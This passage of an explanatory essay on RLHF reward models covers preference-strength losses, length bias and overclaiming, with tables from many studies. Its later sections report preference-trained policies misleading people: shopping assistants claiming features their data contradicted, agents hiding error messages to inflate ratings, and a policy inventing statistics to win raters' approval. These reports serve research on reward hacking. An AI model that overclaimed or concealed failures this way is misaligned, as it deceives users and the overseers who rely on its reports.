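Suppose raters compare a bold answer with a plain one 100 times. Each wins 50 times, but the bold answer's wins are always graded "much better" and the plain answer's wins "slightly better". The plain loss ignores the grades, so it scores the two answers equally. A margin loss with margins of 3 and 1 puts the bold answer ahead by 1 point, and a scaled loss with weights of 3 and 1 puts it ahead by 1.1. At β = 1, a 1-point lead raises a policy's share of bold answers from 50 to 73 percent.

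If the grades were reversed, training would move the policy just as far toward the plain answer. Scoring preference strength amplifies whatever qualities go with strong grades, with no built-in bias toward exaggeration. Whether those qualities are showiness or substance depends on the raters and the questions.

The score must also keep rising with the feature beyond the range of answers that raters compared. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, lists this kind of extrapolation as one of the two approximations on which RLHF rests. The other is that scores for single answers can stand in for preferences between pairs. In the length example, a shift of 50 words is one standard deviation, and raters would have seen many answers of 250 words. With β at 0.02, the formula predicts a shift of 250 words, to an average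 of 450. That is five standard deviations above the starting model's average, and raters would have compared almost no answers that long. If the reward model's scores level off at 300 words, most of the predicted drift won't happen.

### Where the argument weakens

Unevenly spaced scores don't do harm by themselves. Gans considers a reward equal to each answer's chance of being acceptable, and proves that the best policy under a KL penalty then shifts toward more acceptable answers on every prompt. His proof requires only that the score rise with that chance, so it also covers scores that stretch the gaps at the top. If a policy can adjust each answer's probability separately and its reward model ranks every answer correctly, training will improve it. Harm requires a reward model that ranks some answers wrongly or a policy that applies the same habit across different prompts. Both are common,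 and wide score gaps mostly make their consequences larger.

Leaving preference strength out of training would not remove the incentive to exaggerate either, because the plain loss sets no upper limit on scores. Adding margins can widen the gaps between scores faster, as the split in the scores of Llama 2's reward model suggests, but the gaps can grow without them.

Plain labels also don't teach the reward model equally from every pair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the Bradley-Terry loss produces larger updates for pairs that look very different to the model. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and the final layer computes the score from that list. The size of the update from one pair is at most

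(1 − σ(Δ)) · k · d

where d is the distance between the two answers' representations and k depends on the model. The first factor measures how wrong the prediction was, which is what ought to drive learning. The distance has no such justification. When the researchers grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the updates still grew with distance.

A refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request lie far apart, while a working computer program and a copy with one logical mistake lie close together. Xie and colleagues didn't test this, but a dramatic answer and a measured one plausibly lie far apart too. If so, a reward model would learn quickly from differences in showiness and slowly from small factual errors.

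Their fix, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance divided by that pair's own distance. The average is a running one, so it follows the model as it changes. They compared NormBT with the losses from the previous section and with label smoothing, which moves every label a little toward 50 percent. They trained every reward model in the comparison on the same 80,000 pairs. The figures are average accuracy on RewardBench.

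| Training method | Based on gemma-2b-it | Based on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 72.25 | 75.24 |
| Margin loss | 71.23 | 74.15 |
| Scaled loss | 72.53 | 74.84 |
| Label smoothing | 69.95 | 74.39 |
| NormBT | 73.57 | 76.96 |

NormBT gained about five points in the reasoning category for both base models, which fits the explanation, since reasoning pairs had the smallest distances. On a second dataset, it beat the plain loss by 1.5 and 1.2 points overall. The margin loss did worse than the plain loss in both comparisons, and Xie and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noisy margins. The models are small, and gains of one or two points are modest. NormBT also removes only part of the distance effect. In the final layer, an ordinary update changes a pair's score gap in proportion to the square of the distance, and with NormBT the change is still proportional to the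 distance.

Reward normalisation is a different sort of obstacle to the argument. Many developers rescale rewards before training on them, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This cancels the overall scale, so scores of 0, 1 and 10 have the same effect as scores of 0, 2 and 20, but it preserves the relative spacing. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.2, 0 and 1.2, which leaves the middle answer neutral. If the top score is 10 instead, they become −0.8, −0.6 and 1.4, so training discourages the middle answer almost as much as the worst one.

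The effect also depends on which answers the developers rescale together. Group relative policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, rescales scores among answers to the same prompt. If a policy writes one plain and one bold answer to each prompt, the better one gets +1 and the other −1, however wide the gap. In the two-style example, the bold answer is ahead on half the prompts and behind on the other half, so the styles tie and the bonus for big wins disappears. Rescaling across many prompts would preserve the bonus. Rescaling within a prompt would often preserve it too if the answers have three or more different scores, because the rescaled scores then depend on the relative sizes of the gaps.

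### Anthropic's clamped labels

The most direct test of the argument is a side experiment in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper that introduced Anthropic's method for training a chatbot to be harmless without human labels for harm. A language model read two answers to a provocative prompt and judged which was less harmful, using a written principle such as choosing what a wise and ethical person would say. The probability it gave each answer became the label for training the reward model.

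In the basic version, the researchers used those probabilities as soft labels. This worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1, and they suspected that was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning they roughly matched how often the judgement was right.

In another version, the judging model reasoned in writing before it answered. It usually named the better option by the end of its reasoning, so its probabilities were near 0 or 1 regardless of how close the comparison was. A policy trained with those probabilities as labels learned to give "more extreme responses". The researchers then clamped the labels, replacing any probability outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. Clamping to between 20 and 80 percent improved the results slightly. Clamping to between 40 and 60 percent improved them further, and the researchers used that range for the paper's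 main results.

| Label for the preferred answer | Score gap at which the loss is lowest |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 |

The tighter the limit on how far ahead one answer could be, the less extreme the policy became, as the argument predicts. The paper doesn't define "extreme", but it reports that when such policies trained for too long, some became too harsh with users who sent harmful prompts. Others added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to such prompts. Raters might welcome a line like that once, so repeating it in most answers is a fair example of exaggeration.

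The evidence is thin, though. Bai and colleagues say they judged these improvements qualitatively, and they give no count of extreme answers with and without clamping. Clamping also changed more than the size of the largest wins. Nearly all the labels had been close to 0 or 1, so nearly all became 0.4 or 0.6, and the gaps the reward model learned from them would have shrunk together. Because every run used the same reinforcement learning settings, the smaller gaps would have acted like a heavier KL penalty, which makes any policy less extreme.

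The reward model learned from about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons labelled by the language model and about 135,000 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. The clamping applied only to the language model's labels, so it also reduced the reward for seeming harmless relative to the reward for being helpful. That alone could explain fewer lectures and less reassurance. Rescaling the scores to a common spread and holding the balance between the two goals fixed would have separated these explanations from the effect of big wins.

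Replications are scarce. In the nearest one, *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) clamped the reward model's predicted probability, rather than the label, to the same 40-to-60 range. They reported 15 percent better coherence in the policy's answers, as judged by another language model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) supports soft labels for a different reason: they reduce what a reward model learns from incorrect and ambiguous preferences. This helps with label noise, but a policy can exaggerate just as well when the reward model has learned from clean labels.

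## How strongly do reward models favour longer answers?

The clamping experiment is hard to interpret partly because there is no agreed way to measure how harsh or extreme an answer is. Length is the best-measured feature that a policy can exaggerate, because anyone can count words, but a long answer is often long for a good reason.

### Three places to measure it

Length bias can enter through the raters, who may choose longer answers more often than shorter ones. Researchers usually measure this by the share of preference pairs in which the longer answer won, where 50 percent means raters favoured neither. The reward model can then give longer answers higher scores. Researchers measure this by the correlation between score and length, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the two are unrelated. The policy can also write longer answers after training than before. Answer length is usually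 counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

Two reward models whose scores correlate equally with length can lengthen a policy's answers by very different amounts, because the correlation doesn't measure how many points an extra word adds. In the drift formula from the previous section, the predicted shift in length equals the correlation, times the standard deviation of the scores, times the standard deviation of the lengths, divided by β. If the correlation is 0.3, the lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words, and β is 0.1, the predicted shift is 150 words when the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and 15 words when they have a standard deviation of 0.1.

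### From longer summaries to longer answers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They kept only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length, but the policies still learned to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's advantage over a model of the same size that only imitated human summaries. Controlling for length reduced raters' preference for the policy's summaries over the human-written ones by about 5 percent, but raters still preferred the policy's summaries about 65 percent of the time.

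Most of the improvement therefore remained. Stiennon and colleagues didn't treat the extra length as a fault in itself. They pointed out that the best length depends on how a reader weighs brevity against coverage. The raters also saw the clearest gains in coverage, and covering more of a post usually takes more words.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that summaries lengthened by similar amounts whether people or a language model had supplied the preferences. They averaged 132 characters before preference training, 161 after training on human preferences, and 164 after training on a language model's. To compare the summaries at equal length, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the win rate from the ratio of the two lengths, then read off its value at a ratio of 1. They acknowledge that this works only if the curve captures how length affects people's choices.

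Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, argued that length mattered much more than researchers had assumed. They fitted a reward model to each of three datasets and used each model to train a policy with seven billion parameters. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, which uses answers from the technical forum StackExchange, the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a conversation and was instructed to make one helpful and the other unhelpful.

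| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |

Singhal and colleagues computed each correlation between length and reward among eight answers to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. WebGPT's labels favour longer answers the least, yet it has the strongest correlation and by far the most growth in answer length. One likely reason is that its reward model had learned little apart from length. That model predicted 61.5 percent of held-out choices correctly, only six points better than always picking the longer answer. The reward models for Stack and RLCD reached 70 and 80 percent.

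The researchers also tracked the score gap on each training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward models had trouble learning from most of the data. When the gap was wide, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher, both when it agreed with the raters and when it didn't. Length therefore had the most influence on the largest score gaps, which matter most when a policy maximises the average score.

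Balancing the labels by length didn't reliably remove the bias. The researchers discarded pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, whatever the size of the length difference. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT it fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6 percent, close to chance. Stack gave the best result, with a correlation of −0.09 and an accuracy of 61.9 percent.

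### Separating length from other gains

A policy's score can rise because its answers get longer or because they get better at the same length. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands. Within each band, they subtracted the average score before training from the average score after it, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

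| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain within bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Stack looks better partly because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so the policy could gain little by writing more.

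The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as large. The share of the gain found among answers of similar length was then 15 percent on WebGPT, 57 percent on Stack and 19 percent on RLCD. Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

The heavier penalty also allows a rough check of the drift formula, which predicts that tripling β will cut the growth in length to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, a larger drop than predicted. On RLCD, it rose slightly instead of falling, from 35 tokens to 38. The formula describes the best possible policy under the penalty, which a training run only approximates, so it explains the direction of the drift better than its exact size.

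Comparing answers within length bands treats every improvement that takes more words as an effect of length. If an answer gains a point by adding a missing step and becomes long enough to move to the next band, the comparison leaves out that improvement. The analysis therefore shows how much of the gain was associated with longer answers, but not how much of it was undeserved.

In their second experiment, the researchers removed the reward model altogether and rewarded the policy only for its length:

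1 − | length / L − 1 |

The target length, L, was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of that length earned a reward of 1, and the reward fell steadily for shorter or longer answers, reaching 0 at twice the target. The researchers used language models that imitate human raters to compare each policy's answers with those of the model before training. They also tried drawing eight answers from the starting model and keeping the longest.

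| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The percentages are win rates against the starting model. A reward based on length alone did about as well as one learned from thousands of preferences. Singhal and colleagues warn that the simulated raters may be biased towards long answers. That bias alone would not explain why the WebGPT policy trained only on length, whose answers averaged just 118 tokens, beat the starting model more often than two other methods that produced longer answers. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty stops the policy from reaching its target length through repetition, so it has to write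 fuller descriptions, which would mean that some of the extra length added useful content.

### When a long answer is warranted

Some prompts need long answers. A travel itinerary takes more words than the name of a capital city. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the link between score and length, but lists as a limitation that human preferences may depend on length. People often prefer thorough explanations, and some users ask for detail.

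Length can also correlate with a quality that raters value for other reasons. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by Reddit users. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for model and prompt. A reward model that favoured honest disagreement would therefore tend to give the longer responses higher scores, even if length itself did not affect its scores.

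A first step is to compare only answers to the same prompt. Scores have no fixed zero, so every answer to one prompt may score 5 points higher than every answer to another. If the first prompt also needs longer answers, pooling the two produces a correlation between length and score that is irrelevant to which answer the policy should write to either prompt.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used five reward models to score 64 answers to each of 512 general instructions. The correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 in absolute value when they pooled all the answers, but only 0.10 when they computed it separately for each prompt. About two thirds of the apparent effect therefore came from differences between prompts.

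This makes some reported correlations hard to interpret. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset for training chatbots, reports a correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The paper concludes that length isn't the dominant factor in the reward model's choices, since chosen answers were only 7.5 percent longer than rejected ones and the longest answer won on only 30.8 percent of prompts. But the longest of five answers would win 20 percent of the time by chance, so it won about one and a half times as often as chance would predict. That may still be reasonable, because the longest answer may have been the best one more often than chance.

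Even for a single prompt, a correlation between length and score can't show whether the longer answers deserved their scores. Researchers can test this more directly by lengthening an answer while trying to keep its substance the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for 100 questions that users had asked chatbots. It followed a method from *RATE* (2024), in which a language model lengthens an answer and then rewrites the long version back to a plain one. The long and plain versions are then compared. Because the model wrote both, its habits of style are less likely to explain a difference in score. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and of chatbots acting as judges.

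The models favoured the wordier version a modest 60.1 percent of the time, and their choices often differed from the human majority's. With 100 questions, the uncertainty is around five percentage points either way. The longer versions also added some information. In the paper's example, a one-sentence answer about exercise lists three benefits, and the longer version adds a recommended daily amount and names a stress hormone. A reader could reasonably prefer either one. The human judgements make the design useful because they show when people thought the added words were worth having.

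### Reward models that mark down long answers

Fein and colleagues used mathematics as a firmer standard, since a correct solution stays correct when it becomes wordier. They had a language model solve primary-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset many times each. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively, then had the model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is in its original or expanded form.

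The study covered five reward models. One dates from 2023 and is built on a small language model called DeBERTa. The other four are recent and rank near the top of public tests. Three of these are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one is from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Reward model | Picks the concise correct solution | Picks the wordy correct solution | Picks the wordy one after correction |
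|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The older model couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually picked the right one when that was much longer. Expanding a correct solution instead made all four newer models more likely to prefer a wrong one, and the Allen Institute's model lost 25 points of accuracy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the newer models' developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers.

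However, the rewriting may have changed more than wordiness. An eight-billion-parameter model rewrote the solutions, with instructions to make each at least two or three times longer, and it may have introduced mistakes or muddled the steps. It is fair to score a muddled solution lower, although a solution with the wrong answer should usually score lower still.

The correction in the last column works on h, the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The researchers averaged the representations of the wordy correct solutions and of the concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and rescaled the difference to a length of 1. This gives a direction, p, along which the two groups differ. They then replaced h with

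h − (p · h) p

before computing the score. The subtraction removes whatever part of the answer's representation lies along p, so that part can no longer affect the score. The method needs no retraining and can target other features in the same way.

On the mathematics problems, it closed most of the gap for three of the newer models and changed their accuracy on concise solutions by less than a point. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy went back to roughly chance, which suggests its apparent skill with wordy solutions had come from their length.

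### What the correction did on new data

The researchers next tried the same correction on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning. They also tried it on the general instructions mentioned above, this time deriving the direction p from a separate set of those instructions.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, before | RewardBench 2, after | Within prompts, before | Within prompts, after |
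|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 0.44 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

(The RewardBench 2 columns pool answers to different prompts and compare ranks, while the other columns use ordinary correlations among answers to the same prompt.)

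On RewardBench 2, the correction almost eliminated DeBERTa's correlation with length but raised the correlation for all four newer models. Fein and colleagues count only the Allen Institute model's increase as significant, because the other models' confidence intervals before and after correction overlap. That is a weak test, since each model scored the same answers both times and comparing the paired scores could detect smaller changes. The interval they report for Skywork-Llama-8B after correction doesn't contain the estimate, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

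They argue that the correction should produce these increases, because it removes a penalty on wordiness and long answers regain some of the score they had unfairly lost. That explanation fits the mathematics problems but is less convincing on RewardBench 2, where all four models already scored longer answers higher on average. A penalty learned from padded arithmetic may have been useful on other kinds of prompt. These correlations pool prompts, so they can't show whether the correction made the models fairer or more biased.

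The within-prompt results are more encouraging, because the correction moved the correlation closer to zero for all five models. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, with and without the correction, and had a language model judge the picks with an adjustment for length. The corrected picks won slightly more than half the time for four models, but only 46 percent of the time for the Allen Institute model.

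On held-out mathematics problems, the correction raised the average accuracy of the reward models' picks from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. The whole increase came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, while the others changed by at most 0.2 points. In this test, the correction helped an older model with a strong length bias but had little practical effect on the newer ones.

Length is one of five biases the paper covers. The others are a bias against hedging and biases towards answers in certain positions in a list, agreement with the user, and the writing style of particular language models. Subtracting a direction also reduced the hedging and position biases in many cases. It failed on agreement, because removing the tendency to endorse a user's wrong answer also removed the tendency to endorse a right one. The reward models favoured a user's wrong answer on 24 to 63 percent of the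 questions they otherwise got right.

### Length and preference strength

These studies show that length can dominate a reward model's score even when its training labels record only which answer was preferred, not how much better it was. None of them compares length bias in models trained with and without preference-strength labels, so they leave open whether those labels make the bias worse.

The nearest evidence is Nvidia's DPO comparison, in which the choice of loss barely changed the length of answers, but those policies weren't trained against a separate reward model. Strength labels could plausibly increase or reduce a reward model's preference for length. If raters mostly choose "much better" when the other answer leaves something out, the labels will give extra weight to pairs in which the longer answer won. If they choose it mostly for factual errors, the labels may shift weight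 away from length.

To compare how strongly reward models favour longer answers, researchers would need to report how many points the score rises per extra hundred words among answers to the same prompt, or train a policy against each reward model and count the words in its answers. The correlation between score and length wouldn't be enough, because it would stay the same if a margin doubled every score gap.

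## Does training on preferences make models overclaim?

When researchers control what a model knows, they can establish overclaiming more easily than needless length, because they can compare the model's claims with the facts before and after training.

### Claims about products the customer can't inspect

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this kind. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth. In the Marketplace test, a language model acts as a shopping assistant. The customer sees the prices of three products and asks which have a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. Only the assistant has a table of the products' features. The researchers edited the cheapest product's entry to list the feature as present, absent or unspecified, which gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language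 model then recorded what the assistant had claimed about that product.

The figures below are the percentage of answers that claimed the product had the feature.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Llama-3-8B, before training | Llama-3-8B, after | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
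| Lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

After preference training, both models usually claimed the feature even when their own table contradicted them. In one conversation from the wider dataset, a customer wanted an OLED television, and the table gave no panel type for two of the three sets. Before training, Llama-2-7B pointed out that this information was missing. Afterwards it wrote that the two sets "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks".

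Training might have confused the models about the facts, so the researchers also asked about the same facts in multiple-choice questions and used the probability the models gave each option as a measure of belief. They computed 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim. This index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs (or reliably reverse them) and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the models had stopped reporting the truth more than they had lost track of it. Multiple-choice probabilities are a rough measure of belief, but the change is large.

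The models came from an earlier study by the same group. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had trained them on 10,000 comparisons per task, all made by a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. It played the customer, decided what to buy, and chose the better of two conversations before finding out whether the product was suitable. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while their real benefit fell. The researchers scored that benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product without the wanted feature, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that had it. With Llama-2-7B, the average ended below zero, so customers would on average have done better to buy nothing.

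### How much of the habit carried over

The 2025 study also counted four kinds of misleading language. Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence, and paltering is the use of true statements to mislead. Empty rhetoric is fluent praise with no substance, while weasel words are vague qualifiers such as "many experts say". OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each answer contained them. The table gives the reported rise after training, in percent. (The text of the paper doesn't specify whether these are percentage points.)

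| | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays one of 100 kinds of assistant, often recommending something with a known flaw, such as a used car whose engine misfires. The Political Neutrality set covers political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. The effects on both were several times smaller than on Marketplace, probably because the models had trained on shopping conversations like those in Marketplace. The headline figures of 55.6 and 57.8 percent come from models trained on a task that rewards overselling, so they are a poor estimate of what preference training does to a general chatbot.

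The judging casts more doubt on the small changes than on the large ones. In two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants, people barely agreed about which answers were misleading, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The o3-mini judge matched the majority 70 to 90 percent of the time, and always did when at least 80 percent of the participants agreed. A 4 percent rise in a category that people can hardly recognise is weak evidence. The evidence on false claims about product features is stronger, because the judge only had to work out what the assistant had claimed, and the researchers already knew the truth.

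The rise in weasel words suggests that training doesn't simply make models bolder. "Could potentially deliver superior picture quality" both hedges and exaggerates. Paltering did the most damage after training. With the other three kinds held constant, an answer that contained it lowered the customer's benefit by 0.89, up from 0.49 before training.

### Deceptive inflation

The simulated customers rewarded false claims because they couldn't see the table. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general account of this problem. Let G be the true value of what a policy did, and let G_obs be the value a rater would expect from the part they can see. The rater's overestimation and underestimation errors are

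E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

At least one of these is always zero, so G_obs = G + E⁺ − E⁻.

In the paper's example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a failed installation is worth −5 and an untouched computer is worth 0. A user who sees an error message knows the installation failed and values the result at −5. A user who sees nothing can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or left the computer untouched. If they think there is an 80 percent chance that it is untouched, they value the result at −1. Hiding the error therefore gains the agent 4 points, entirely because the user overestimates the result.

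A reward model fitted to such users' choices learns G_obs instead of G. The policy with the highest average G_obs looks at least as good as the policy with the highest average G. If the first policy is actually worse, its average E⁺ must be higher, its average E⁻ lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy appears to do better than it does. Lowering E⁻ can also be harmful if the policy gives up real value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. Their proof assumes unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, except that the raters compare expected values instead of true ones.

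In this theory, the score gap between two answers is proportional to the difference in the value raters expect from them, so a bigger claim earns a bigger score as long as raters believe it. But if users took silence as a sign that the agent had hidden an error, hiding errors would gain it nothing. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy between believed and actual value disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the policy behaves, though no real rater does.

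The shopping experiments are good evidence that hidden information caused the overclaiming. Liang and colleagues also trained models on choices that the simulated customer made after learning how the purchase had turned out. Satisfaction and real benefit then rose together, and the assistant admitted when none of the products had the feature. The customer still only picked the better of two conversations, so showing it the outcome was enough to reverse the trend.

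### Real people and wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran an older experiment with human raters, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a policy based on Llama-2-7B to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The policy chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them.

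The researchers used two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. With it, the raters' false approvals rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and with it false approvals rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The policy's accuracy hardly improved in either case. Raters guessing at random would approve half of the wrong answers, so by the end these raters were doing worse than chance.

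Some of this was exaggeration. The trained policy invented statistics and quotations that raters found convincing, and one rater cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing with a wrong answer. But the policy also contradicted itself less often, which makes an argument more persuasive without inflating any claim. The false approval rate doesn't distinguish exaggeration from better consistency. The study therefore shows that preference training can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how much of that comes from overclaiming.

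Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so the raters had to rely on the policy's argument to find the relevant part. In Lang and colleagues' terms, they saw only part of what they were judging. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for correct answers instead, it misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. Wen and colleagues also report that false approvals of computer programs rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent, but in that experiment they rewarded passing two simple tests, so the result isn't evidence about preferences.

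### Stated confidence

A model can also overclaim by sounding surer than it should. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a public reward model on questions about capital cities, using openings such as "I think it's" as the responses. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by expressions of certainty at 0.82, and hedges scored lowest at −1.86.

Readers may treat plain statements much like expressions of certainty. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90 percent of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. When an answer was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90 percent of the time. A policy that learns to drop its hedges can therefore mislead readers even if it doesn't add words like "certainly".

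Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.9-point gap between a plain statement and a hedge means that the plain statement would win 99.7 percent of comparisons. In the human preference data used to train this reward model, people chose hedged texts only 9 percent less often than plain ones, which would correspond to a gap of about 0.2 at most. The comparison is rough because the human texts differed in many other ways, and the test responses were fragments with no answer in them, unlike most of the reward model's training data. Still, it suggests that a reward model can turn a mild human preference into a very large score gap without any labels for preference strength.

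Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to stated confidence by adding a confidence score to copies of the same answer. They told the reward models that the scale ran from 0 to 10, and compared copies rated 7 to 10 with copies rated 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when the answer was the worse of the two in the original benchmark. This is close to a pure test of overclaiming, since only the stated confidence differed. However, chatbots rarely end their answers with a confidence score, and the answers in most preference data don't either.

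The evidence that the policy picks up this bias is mixed. On a set of common-sense questions, models trained on preferences gave mostly high confidence ratings, while the same models gave a wider range of ratings before that training. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning worsened calibration error, which is the average distance between stated confidence and actual accuracy. But in its results for Llama3-8B, the error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. For Mistral-7B, it rose in most comparisons, usually by less than two points.

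Some of the improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. If a model always gives 100 percent confidence, its calibration error equals its error rate. On school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B remained just as overconfident, but its accuracy rose from 55 to 74 percent. Its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26, almost exactly matching its error rates of 0.45 and 0.26.

Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score during training:

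r′ = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A confidence of 1 doubles the score's distance from the average, and a confidence of 0 moves the score to the average. An answer that scores 1 point below average therefore falls to 2 points below if the stated confidence is 1. On the common-sense questions, when Llama3-8B answered without reasoning first, the calibration error was 0.17 with ordinary training, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted score, while accuracy hardly changed.

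With this adjustment, expressing confidence raises the reward for an answer the reward model scores highly and lowers it for one it scores poorly. If the reward model overrates an answer, confidence makes the mistaken reward larger, so the method depends on the accuracy of the original scores.

Later work avoids that problem by using questions with known answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out which rewards encourage a model to be both accurate and honest about its confidence. Suppose the only reward is a penalty equal to the squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model can then score perfectly by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with a confidence of zero. One proposed remedy, which the paper builds on, adds a fixed reward for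 being correct. If that reward is 1 and an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s²

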